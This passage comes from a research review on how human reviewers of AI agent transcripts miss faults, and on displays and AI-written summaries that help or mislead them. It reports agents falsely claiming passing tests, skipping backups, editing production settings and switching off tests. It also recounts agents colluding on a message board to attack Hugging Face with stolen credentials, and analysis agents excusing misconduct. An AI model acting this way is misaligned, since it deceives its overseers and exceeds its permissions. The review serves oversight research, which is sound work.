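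These were software faults in a single project and had nothing to do with memory, but they show how much a reviewer needs to look for. Good evidence of a backup would include the file's size, when the agent created it, and ideally a test in which someone restored the data.

An agent's false claim to have checked something can also be hard to spot if the agent did something similar to the check. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had searched for text in the test files and never run the tests. A reviewer who remembered only that the agent had worked with the tests would find its claim easy to believe.

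An agent's claim that it tested its work can be true but weak evidence that the work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build up features in stages, 45% of the stages where the agents' own tests covered every requirement still failed the benchmark's hidden tests. A reviewer who confirms that the tests ran still needs to check whether they could have revealed a fault.

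### A wrong detail in a familiar step

The silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted provide the most direct evidence for any of the eight predictions, because participants were checking an agent's work. Participants fixed the code that ignored refunds far more often than the code that wrongly merged classes, where the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Between those extremes, three in 12 fixed a function that dropped gym members who attended more than one class, and four in 12 fixed one that kept a machine's first status reading instead of its latest. Their average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on all six tasks.

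This fits the prediction that people miss a small wrong detail when everything around it looks right. But the defects differed in more than size, since some were also much easier to expose by testing. Someone relying on memory instead of having the code on screen would presumably do worse.

People who judge an agent by its general approach may be especially likely to miss such details. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying that the agent's process had been "reasonable". An agent can follow a reasonable process and still use the wrong file. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also warns that developers who only scan long, complex runs miss important details.

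### Linking facts that are far apart

Some breaches, such as opening the outside file at step 310, become visible only when a reader connects two distant steps.

Psychologists study this kind of connection by putting contradictions into short stories. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* recounts a well-known example in which Mary is a strict vegetarian but orders a cheeseburger and fries a few sentences later. Readers usually slow down at such sentences, so they seem to register the conflict in some way, but they often don't become aware of it.

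In *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026), 180 people read 20 stories and judged whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In one story, two elderly men watch a card game in a park, and one of them later wants to go back to the chess game. An unrelated passage, averaging 69 words, separated the contradictory details. Participants had seen an example of a contradiction and knew they were looking for more, but they caught only 57% of the contradictions. They wrongly flagged 4% of the equivalent sentences in stories without a contradiction. In *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023), readers overlooked almost half of such contradictions, even though the same texts had slowed readers down in a separate experiment.

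Most of Frick and Schüler's participants had not forgotten the earlier detail. After all 20 stories, a surprise test asked, for example, which game the men in the park had played. For stories with a contradiction, people chose the earlier detail, or said that both had appeared, about 80% of the time. Since they had caught only 57% of the contradictions, in roughly a fifth of cases they could identify the earlier detail but had not noticed the conflict. (Some people must have guessed correctly, so the true share may be lower.)

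An experiment in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* suggests a larger role for memory. Readers who missed a contradiction in a brief paragraph often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the contradiction away. This is compatible with the previous finding, because recalling a statement unaided is harder than choosing it from a list. The proposed explanation was that these readers trusted their overall interpretation of the text, or their existing beliefs, too much. A reviewer convinced that the agent kept to the project folder might likewise explain away the file at step 310.

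Readers seldom look back far enough to find the earlier detail. In an eye-tracking experiment in *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?*, people read texts in which a phrase referred incorrectly to something mentioned earlier. They noticed a difficulty, but mostly looked back within the same line and rarely more than a line or two. The original mention was further back, so they apparently resolved the problem from memory.

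The connection is presumably much harder to make across 309 steps than across 69 words, though nobody has measured this. But distance can't be the whole problem. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein placed contradictory sentences next to each other and told people to search for contradictions. Some readers still missed them and rated their understanding as high, especially when the contradiction came at the end of a three-paragraph text. Transcript reviewers do have the advantage of knowing from the start that the agent's rules matter, whereas nobody reading about a card game would expect it to matter later.

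Reviewers may miss more contradictions when one of the conflicting details appears only in a screenshot. In two further experiments, Frick and Schüler put the earlier detail only in a picture, and people missed even more of the contradictions. A reviewer of a web-browsing agent may have to compare a written instruction with something visible only in an image.

Language models also have difficulty with scattered evidence. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on finding decisions that a user should verify. In one example, an agent's cleanup step risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. The evidence about such a decision may be spread across several messages, tool outputs and files. In most of the tests, the models were better at finding the decisions and the evidence when a program had first grouped related material. This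 is not direct evidence about human memory, but it suggests that the difficulty comes partly from how transcripts arrange the evidence.

### When several runs look alike

In psychology, a repeated event is a series of similar experiences, such as reading many runs of one task, and each experience is an instance. Smołka and Rubínová explain that people remember accurately what usually happens in a repeated event but have trouble with the details of a particular instance. People often remember a real detail but assign it to the wrong instance.

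Much of the research is on children. In an experiment by Connolly and Lindsay, some children attended one play session and others attended four. Those who attended four were harder to mislead about details that were the same every time, such as waving a silver wand. Studies disagree about details that changed, such as which paper model the children made, and in some, children with more experience were easier to mislead. In a set of database runs, copying the tables would be a constant detail and a one-time breach would be a changing one.

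Smołka and Rubínová showed adults four films of surveillance missions, then measured these mix-ups with a multiple-choice test on the first mission. For details that the later account had mentioned only in general terms, unwarned participants chose a detail from another mission 31.5% of the time and an entirely new one about 10% of the time. The wrong options were three details from other missions and two new ones, so random guessing would have split the errors three to two. The actual split was about three to one, which guessing alone doesn't explain.

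The form of the question made a large difference. Participants gave details from the wrong mission in 11% of cases when they answered open questions, but in only 2.5% when they wrote down everything they remembered, mainly because they left so much out. An accurate later account helped. When it repeated the true detail, unwarned participants chose a detail from another mission only 14% of the time in the multiple-choice test.

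Each film lasted about a minute and a half, and the whole session took less than an hour. Evaluators who read long transcripts over several days might make more of these errors, unless they keep notes on each run.

A reviewer who remembers a breach in the wrong run can reach two wrong verdicts. Suppose an agent reads a file outside its permitted scope in the second run, but the reviewer remembers it happening in the third. The reviewer then wrongly clears the second run and wrongly blames the third. The total number of breaches would still be correct, so a colleague who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

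### Success and suspicion

The prediction that reviewers are likely to miss an early breach when the run later succeeds is an inference from research on outcomes and stories. Researchers could run a simple test by showing two groups of reviewers the same edit to the production settings, with one group seeing it in a run that ends well and the other in a run that ends badly.

The way researchers collect examples of misconduct could hide this effect. For one part of their benchmark, Sun and colleagues used real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. This is a sensible way to find decisions that matter to users, but it would miss any breach that the user never noticed because it did no visible harm.

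Forgetting the word "production" hides a breach in the original run, but suspicion may lead a reviewer to remember a breach that did not happen. *More than true or false* describes research in which readers mainly sought information that agreed with their beliefs, although they sometimes examined contrary information more closely. Suppose that in another run the agent edits only the test settings, as its instructions allow. A reviewer who thinks the agent is careless, and who remembers only an edit to "a settings file", might fill in the word "production" and wrongly conclude that the agent broke its instructions.

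Suspicion can also make people check more carefully. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed a task after expecting to pass all three. This made the participant suspect "a trap in the questions" and check the next tasks more thoroughly.

If suspicion only makes people more willing to object, Frick and Schüler's results give a rough idea of the trade-off. Their readers caught 57% of contradictions and wrongly flagged 4% of sound sentences, which corresponds to a d′ (sensitivity) of about 1.9 and a reluctance score of 0.79. At the same d′, a reader with a reluctance score of zero would catch 83% of contradictions and wrongly flag 17% of sound sentences.

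Suppose these rates applied to whole runs, and 20 runs in every 1,000 contained a breach. The more reluctant reviewer would catch about 11 of the 20 and wrongly accuse the agent in 39 other runs. The less reluctant one would catch about 17 and wrongly accuse the agent in 167. Rates from story reading won't be accurate for transcripts, but when breaches are rare, being more willing to object will usually add far more false accusations than correct ones. Reviewers could avoid many false accusations by finding the step and the rule it broke before they accuse the agent.

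### Ranking the faults in the database run

The table ranks the four faults in the database run and the false closing report, starting with the one a reviewer is most likely to miss. The order is a judgement based on indirect evidence and is least certain in the middle.

| Rank | Fault | Why reviewers might miss it | Why they might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No backup | There is no step to notice, and the plan, the reviewer's script and the closing report all suggest a backup | The instructions require one |
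| 2 | Outside file at step 310 | It looks like dozens of permitted reads, and the rule came 309 steps earlier | It is fairly recent when the reviewer gives a verdict |
| 3 | Production settings at step 140 | The file name resembles the permitted one, and the edit did no visible harm | The word "production" may alarm an engineer |
| 4 | False closing report | It describes what the reviewer expected to happen | Seeing through either misleading claim is enough |
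| 5 | Switched-off test at step 260 | The run succeeded, so the step may seem unimportant | It is odd, and it follows a visible failure |

Reviewers are more likely to miss the outside file than the production settings, partly because they can either overlook the file's location or forget that the rule covers reading as well as changing files. The agent also reads far more files than it edits, so rechecking all the reads would take longer than rechecking all the edits.

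How likely reviewers are to miss the false report depends on whether they notice the other faults. A reviewer who notices that there was no backup will realise that the report is false. One who doesn't may still see that "all tests pass" is misleading, but only by remembering the switched-off test and connecting it to that claim.

Suppose that 30% of reviewers notice the missing backup and 80% remember the switched-off test. Suppose also that 57% of those who remember the test make the connection, the rate at which Frick and Schüler's participants caught contradictions. If these chances are independent, the share of reviewers who recognise that the report is misleading is:

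0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.57 ≈ 0.62

So 38% of reviewers would miss the false report, compared with 70% for the missing backup and 20% for the switched-off test. If 70% of reviewers noticed the missing backup, rather than 30%, only 16% would miss the false report, making it the easiest of the five to catch.

### Where the theories disagree

Forgetting should mainly make reviewers miss early steps, while declining attention should mainly make them miss late ones. Theories of forgetting and of attention therefore make opposite predictions about whether reviewers are more likely to miss the production edit or the outside file. The Moses illusion could make reviewers miss the production edit wherever it occurs in the run.

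The missing backup ranks first because making a backup is such a typical step. But if the explicit rule is enough to make most reviewers check for one, the missing backup would rank lower and the outside file would probably rank first. The same could happen among reviewers who never read the closing report, if the report contributes more to the false memory than the script does.

The switched-off test ranks last because reviewers should recognise such an odd act, but outcome bias could lead them to excuse it. Its rank therefore depends on whether they are asked about the test itself or about the agent's conduct in general.

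## Display designs that support checking against the record

Each fault in the database run leaves evidence in the transcript, even if it is only a missing backup command. A good display would help reviewers find that evidence, so that their verdicts depended less on memory. Researchers and companies have built several such displays, but few studies have measured whether people who use them judge agents more accurately.

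### Flowchart, citations or checklist

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays after finding that people missed errors in the ordinary log of the web agent Magentic-UI. Twelve employees of a large technology company, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined returning to find that the agent had finished a task they had given it, then decided whether its answer was correct. The original log stayed open beside each display.

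The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The checklist listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

| Display | Faulty answers judged correctly | Sound answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
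|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column rests on only 23 judgements per display, and the checklist beat the flowchart by 15 to nine. Each display had its own three tasks, and the checklist's may have been easier. Participants went back to the original log eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, so reading more of the record could explain part of the checklist's lead.

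The flowchart may have done worst because it keeps the gist of a run but drops the details, which can make a faulty process look reasonable. In the database case, a box labelled "update settings" would look fine to anyone who didn't open it. Seeing evidence on the display could be just as reassuring. One participant accepted a wrong answer after noting that the display showed the information they would have relied on.

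### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the passage or screenshot behind it, and an icon marked each requirement as met (green tick), contradicted (red cross) or unknown (yellow question mark). Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log, and half the answers were faulty.

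The results use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread in the scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation of the two sets of scores combined, and J is a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, people who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the old one, a difference of 1.18. The standard deviation was about 1.34 and J was 0.96, so g is 0.96 × 1.18 ÷ 1.34, or 0.85.

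When people found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old (g = 0.18), a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 faulty answers with either display, and that the difference came from two sound answers they wrongly rejected with the old one.

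| Answer and judgement | Confidence with old display | Confidence with new display |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, recognised | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Faulty, missed | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Sound, accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the old display, people who accepted an answer were clearly less confident when it was faulty, so a manager could have used low confidence as a reason to check the answer again. This difference in confidence disappeared with the new display.

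With a sample of only 12 people, all of these estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display might moderately reduce accuracy or greatly improve it. The interval for speed, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, and the interval for confidence after a missed error, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it. These last two intervals are also approximate, because the calculation treats answers from the same 12 people as independent. Even when everyone uses both displays, a study of this size has a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.8 or more. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.18 would take about 240 people ((1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.18²), if each person's scores on the two displays were moderately correlated.

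Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the icons by hand and deliberately matched them to the log, so a requirement wrongly logged as met still got a tick. A display built this way could show a green tick beside "make a backup" based on the database agent's false claim. A participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident".

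Accuracy may also have failed to improve because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, which could have reduced the difference between the two displays. A developer can't easily redo a 400-step migration, so a good display might make more difference to someone reviewing one.

### Links from claims to evidence

A display can link each statement in a closing report to the step that supports it. This would help readers recover forgotten details, such as an exact file name. The links could also reduce source confusion by showing whether a remembered fact came from a command's output or from the agent's own account.

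The best result for links comes from documents rather than transcripts. *Traceable Text* (2024) reports that readers answered questions faster and more accurately when phrases in an AI-written summary linked to source passages, particularly when the summary contained false statements. The test used one kind of source text and narrow questions that told readers what to look up. Participants in the web-agent study had to work out for themselves where an answer might be wrong, which may be why links helped them less.

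A claim can link to a passage that doesn't support it. For example, "I took a backup" could link to the plan at step 12, and a hurried reviewer might take the link itself as proof. The display should therefore label each passage as command output, a file or the agent's own words, and mark a claim as unsupported if only the agent's words back it up.

Links from the closing report also can't expose anything the report leaves out. The database agent didn't mention the production settings or the outside file, so reviewers would have no phrase to click. One participant in the second web-agent study worried that citations would "force us to go on the same path" as the agent. Links that start from the rules would avoid this. The rule about settings would open a list of every edit to a settings file, with full paths, and the rule about the project folder would open a list of every file read, sorted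 by location. The outside file would then appear on its own instead of among dozens of permitted reads. Showing the rule and the action side by side would also help with breaches that depend on two distant steps.

### Marking a step that is missing

A reviewer may falsely remember the agent performing a routine step, such as a backup. A skipped step has no entry in the transcript to click on, so the display has to show the gap, for example as "Backup: planned at step 12, no backup command found". A program could produce this by taking the required steps from the instructions and searching the agent's commands for each one.

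Participants in the second web-agent study valued something similar. One ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two displays suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any".

Deciding that a step is absent is the hard part. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, two annotators judged 40 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing any labels. Their agreement score for whether the agent had verified its work was only 0.29, where 0 is chance. An automatic detector agreed no better with either annotator. It counted an agent stuck in a loop as checking its work because the agent had repeated the same call.

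Backups are more definite than verification, but a program could still miss one. The agent might run the backup from inside a script with an uninformative name, or a cloud service might make one automatically. An absence mark should show what the program searched for, and it needs a separate state for "cannot tell". The program should not display a tick just because it found the word "backup", since the agent could have created a folder with that name and left it empty.

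### Dividing a transcript into episodes

People naturally divide continuous activity into episodes, a process psychologists call event segmentation. Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues theorize that people constantly predict what will happen next and, when their predictions suddenly fail, update their mental model of the situation and experience a boundary between events. *Neural state changes during movie watching relate to episodic memory* notes that boundaries tend to fall where the location, time or goal changes. Viewers of the same film largely agree on where the boundaries are.

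*Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory* (Gold, Zacks and Flores, 2017) tested whether pointing out the boundaries between events improves memory. People watched films of about six minutes that showed someone making breakfast, preparing a party or planting window boxes. In the edited versions, the film slowed and froze for a second, either at boundaries or halfway between them, while a bell rang and an arrow pointed at the object in use. Afterwards, viewers of the edited films saw stills of the marked moments.

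In the first experiment, with 98 people, viewers recalled 37% of the actions at boundaries when the film marked the boundaries and 27% when it was unedited. The arrows and the extra pictures might have caused the improvement, so the second experiment, with 80 people, dropped the arrows and gave viewers of the unedited film a sped-up replay. Viewers then recalled 36% of these actions with marked boundaries and 28% without. In *Cueing natural event boundaries improves memory in people with post-traumatic stress disorder*, Pitts, Eisenberg and colleagues (2023) used the same method with 74 people who had experienced trauma, about half of whom had the disorder. Recall of the whole film was 29% with marked boundaries and 25% without.

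This is fairly consistent evidence that marking boundaries helps people remember what happened at those points, but weaker evidence that dividing up transcripts would prevent false memories. In Gold and colleagues' experiments, people remembered no more of the actions that neither version marked, and they recognised pictures from the film better in the first experiment but not in the second. Pitts and colleagues also note that people seldom report false details in this kind of recall test, so it could hardly have shown a reduction in them.

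Where the boundaries fall seems to matter. Gold and colleagues describe an earlier study of a television detective programme in which advertisements improved memory when they came between events and impaired it when they interrupted one. Breaking a transcript every 50 steps might therefore be worse than leaving it whole. A better rule would be to start a new episode when the agent changes its goal or the system it is working on. In the database run, that would put a boundary at step 140, where the agent moves from the test system to production, and draw attention to the edit that most needs checking.

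Dividing a run into episodes can also impair memory. *Knock, knock* reports that event boundaries weaken the links between memories on either side, and that people are less likely to retrieve what they encountered just before a boundary. A reviewer might find it even harder to connect the outside file at step 310 with the rule at step 1. The display could compensate by repeating the rules at the top of every episode.

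Episode headings should also describe the commands that ran. If a program took headings from the agent's plan, it could title an early episode of the database run "Backup and table copying", which would give reviewers the same false detail as the closing report.

### Notes and marks made while reading

Dubois and colleagues advise people who explore transcripts to note the patterns they see and where those patterns occurred. For someone judging a single run, notes can preserve details they would otherwise forget and concerns that would seem smaller in hindsight.

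A vague note such as "Step 140: changed settings" records only the gist, and it could even discourage the reviewer from going back, since they seem to have dealt with that step already. Bartlett's participants tended to keep the form of their first written version, including its errors. A useful note includes the full path, the step number and what seemed wrong. Software can record most of this by saving the exact text when the reviewer presses a key to mark a step. It can also save the name of the run, which would stop an evaluator from later attributing a breach to the wrong one of several similar runs.

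Reviewers can't take notes on what they fail to notice, and their attention may fade before they reach the important step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of their assistant's output. A short pause for notes at the end of each episode might help, although it would lengthen the review.

Marking only suspicious steps can also distort a reviewer's verdict, because the resulting list leaves out the context that might excuse those steps. Saving a few steps before and after each marked step would make the list fairer.

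### A provisional verdict before the closing report

The display could hide the agent's closing report until the reviewer has written down, for each rule, whether the agent followed it, which step shows this and how sure they are. That way, the report can't influence the reviewer's first verdict. The display would then reveal the report and keep both the first verdict and any revised one, so that a colleague could see what had changed.

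In the database case, a reviewer with a false memory from the plan might confidently answer that the agent made a backup. The form's request for a step number could expose the error, because the reviewer would look for the command and find only the plan before the agent could confirm the false memory. Without that request, the form would only record the false memory earlier.

Once the report appears, the display could list each action claimed in the report that the reviewer did not record. These claims are the most likely to add something false, so pointing them out should be more useful than a general warning about errors in closing reports.

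Hiding the closing report doesn't hide everything the agent said about its work, because the transcript also contains its plan and running comments. Reviewers might also become attached to their first verdict and, like the auditors in Libby and Trotman's study, remember more of the evidence that supports it. Calling that verdict provisional may not prevent this. Asking for an early verdict would be a "cognitive forcing function", a design feature that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing such features.

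### What the existing tools offer

Several review tools already include some of these features. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Transluce system that summarises transcripts, searches them by meaning and groups the results. Clicking part of a summary opens the matching place in the transcript. A search of customer-service runs found two in which Claude gave a customer a $100 voucher against the airline's policy, once in sympathy over the death of the customer's wife. Docent can also rerun an agent from a chosen point with altered input, which lets an investigator test an explanation. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that its summaries often reported problems that weren't there. More recently, Transluce's *Analysis Plans* adds a view of every step in an automated analysis, including the prompt and its results, and lets users require their approval before a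 model reads anything.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes an open-source tool that runs "scanners" over transcripts. A scanner either searches for particular words or uses a language model to answer a question, and its answer can include references to the messages it relied on. Users can measure a scanner's accuracy by comparing its answers with labels that people have assigned, but this doesn't measure the accuracy of the reviewer who reads the results. By default, the function that prepares messages for a custom scanner leaves out system messages, where developers often put an agent's standing rules. A scanner meant to detect broken rules might then never receive those rules unless the user changes the setting.

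*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) builds on Inspect Scout to show a whole run on one timeline. The timeline combines events the software recorded, such as messages from a human operator, with labels a language model assigned to each stage of the work. Every item links to its source. The demonstration uses a research agent that, with its helper agents, generated about 13 million tokens. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the language model labelled only two as forming hypotheses and none as designing an analysis.

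A reader scrolling through the raw transcript would struggle to notice such a gap. But Pilditch and colleagues warn that a missing label is weak evidence of a missing activity, partly because each output could have only one main label. They had the model label everything five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of outputs. A grey strip on the timeline shows where the labels differed, but matching labels can still be wrong. Transect's labels for helper agents also describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. Keeping that difference visible is important for a reviewer prone to remember a plan as an action.

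Sun and colleagues used their benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test evidence views, which group each user demand in a transcript with the actions that followed and the agent's response. Each item includes a reference to the original passage. A program builds the views using fixed rules instead of a language model, so it can't invent events. In real coding sessions, seven of the eight models scored higher at identifying decisions to check when they had the views.

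None of this evidence shows whether people reach more accurate verdicts with the tools. Pilditch and colleagues offer a case study, Meng and colleagues give examples of problems found, Meridian Labs provides a way to check scanners, and Sun and colleagues tested models. The examples show that the tools can reveal real faults, but they can't show how many faults a reviewer would miss because a tool didn't flag them.

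### When a display makes review worse

That risk depends on how far reviewers rely on the marks. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch a certain fault with probability p, the program behind the marks catches it with probability q, and the reviewer relies entirely on the marks in a share r of cases. The chance of catching the fault is then:

r × q + (1 − r) × p

Suppose, hypothetically, that r is 0.5. If reviewers alone would notice a missing backup 30% of the time and the program would flag it 90% of the time, the marks raise detection to 60%. If reviewers alone would notice a wrong file name 50% of the time and the program would flag it only 20% of the time, the marks lower detection to 35%. The same display can therefore help with one fault and do harm with another. Success with backups might also lead reviewers to trust the marks more in general, which would raise r for file names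 too.

In the third web-agent study, participants often checked the parts where they could easily tell right from wrong, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One predicted that with so many requirements they would check only some. A neat list of four rules in a transcript display could narrow reviewers' attention in the same way, so that they miss faults no rule mentions, such as the misleading claim that all tests pass.

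Review time is a smaller concern on the present evidence. In the second study, reviewers took about a third longer with the checklist than with the other displays, but in the third study they were no slower with the combined display than with the ordinary log. Both studies used annotations the researchers made by hand. Automatic annotations would contain mistakes of their own, and reviewers would also need time to find those.

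Green ticks are the hardest marks to justify, because a mistaken one removes the reviewer's reason to check the transcript. In the database run, it could appear beside the most serious fault. A mistaken red cross or question mark wastes only a minute or two, because it prompts the reviewer to check. A cautious display would omit ticks and show the command and its output instead. Reviewers could also read one randomly chosen unmarked episode from each run in full. If they kept finding faults in these episodes, they would know not to rely on the marks.

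## How AI-written summaries help and mislead reviewers

A good display helps reviewers who have time to open the transcript. But sometimes an agent, or a large group of agents, produces far more text than anyone can read, and reviewers then rely on summaries written by AI models. A reviewer who reads only the summary can remember only what was in it, including any errors.

### The Hugging Face investigation

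In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks began to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators onto its premises for six days, two from the research non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research.

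The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. If a novel has 90,000 words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading that much once would take about 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to look for patterns and pick out a few passages for people to read.

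These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which would take one person more than 25 hours to read at 400 words a page. METR found that the pages were often hard to understand and that the most important findings often didn't stand out. Checking the agents' work was also hard, because a single message or line of reasoning meant little without a lot of context. The investigators deferred to the agents to a substantial extent, which they describe as a limitation.

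AI-written summaries can mislead reviewers when errors go uncaught. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

The analysis agents also tended to side with the agent under review, so a second opinion from a model with the same bias adds little. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board", meaning the other agents on the message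 board. Albergotti likens this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved.

METR could not rule out deliberate deception either, because some of the attacking agents were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no specific case, but were not confident they would have noticed one.

The investigators concluded that their own impressions were "likely colored" by the analysis agents' biases. They had not read some of the transcripts behind their anecdotes closely enough to verify what happened. When they did read a passage, an AI model had usually selected it and often explained it as well. Their position resembled that of the students who learned about Nancy's worry before reading about her day, and who later remembered details that fitted it. Nobody tested the investigators' memory, so the comparison is only a guess about how the agents' biases might have affected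 their impressions.

The investigators defend their use of AI by saying that a similar investigation without it would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The reading time alone shows that they are right, but this doesn't make the AI's output more reliable. The investigators accept this and say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They also think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

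People can also accept an agent's explanation of its actions too readily. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had attacked real computer systems during hacking tests, apparently because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. After a closer analysis, Anthropic decided that the reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

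A transcript can itself be false, so even a perfect summary is only as reliable as the record behind it.

### Selection, compression and merging

Systems that summarise many runs usually do so in several stages. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic built to detect misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model first summarises each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries, typically all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing representative interactions. It also assigns a level of harm, which helps staff decide which reports to read.

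Merging summaries can reveal things that no single summary would. For example, someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or defrauding advertisers, and only the pattern across many interactions shows which. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically mention them.

But information can be lost at every stage. The first is selection, when a person or program decides which material to include. Anthropic's first search for the hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff later found these while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation, and discovered a fourth incident among them. A reader of the original findings could not have known that anything was missing. Anthropic then ran a simple automatic scan over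 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Summaries also lose information through compression. To reduce a 200,000-token transcript to 400 tokens, the model has to predict which details matter, and it can omit an important one, such as "production" in a file name. The summary is much like a person's gist memory, but every later reader gets the same gist.

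Merging the summaries into a final report removes more detail. The model that writes the report works from the summaries, so it cannot restore a detail that an earlier stage dropped. It is also likely to favour what many runs have in common over something that happened once.

If each stage keeps a given detail with some probability, the chance that it reaches the final reader is:

selection × compression × merging

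Suppose the word "production" has chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 of surviving three successive steps, the last of which is merging the summaries. The word then reaches the reader 18% of the time. Even perfect merging would raise this only to 45%, because half of the summaries that should contain the word already omit it. These numbers are invented, but with real ones too, better merging could not restore a word lost in the earlier steps.

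Sumers and colleagues had Anthropic staff compare summaries of single interactions with the originals. The staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Those are good results for a model from 2024, though summaries with minor faults could still pass. With 4% falling short on accuracy, a report that merges 100 summaries would on average draw on four that are not accurate enough.

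The quality of the merged reports is harder to measure. When reviewers agreed with a report that suggested misuse, they opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues say the reports were highly reliable. But this procedure is much better at catching false alarms than at catching reports that make harmful activity look harmless, because reviewers have no reason to check the interactions behind a reassuring report. The system was also built to judge users, who don't write a closing report on their own conduct for the model to repeat.

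### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also state more than its source supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity such as "75%" so that a result seems to apply to everyone, turning a past result into a present-tense fact, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Three of the models produced broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries of medical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as experts' summaries of the same articles.

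Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy did not reduce the number of broad conclusions in its summaries. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote after a simple request and 80 of those it wrote after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and most of their summaries were no broader than the originals.

The same changes could easily affect an account of an agent's run. "The agent ran 46 tests, which passed, and switched off one" could become "All tests pass". An agent can make this change in its own report, before any summariser sees it. In Transluce's study, an agent announced that it had converted the tests after deleting one it couldn't convert.

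All ten of those models are now old, but newer ones still overstate. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six recent systems whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions, all of them new. The systems made 43 claims that an earlier paper answered a question completely or in all but one important respect, and 34 were wrong. When the same models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34, so they could usually recognise the error but still made it when writing a flowing answer. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

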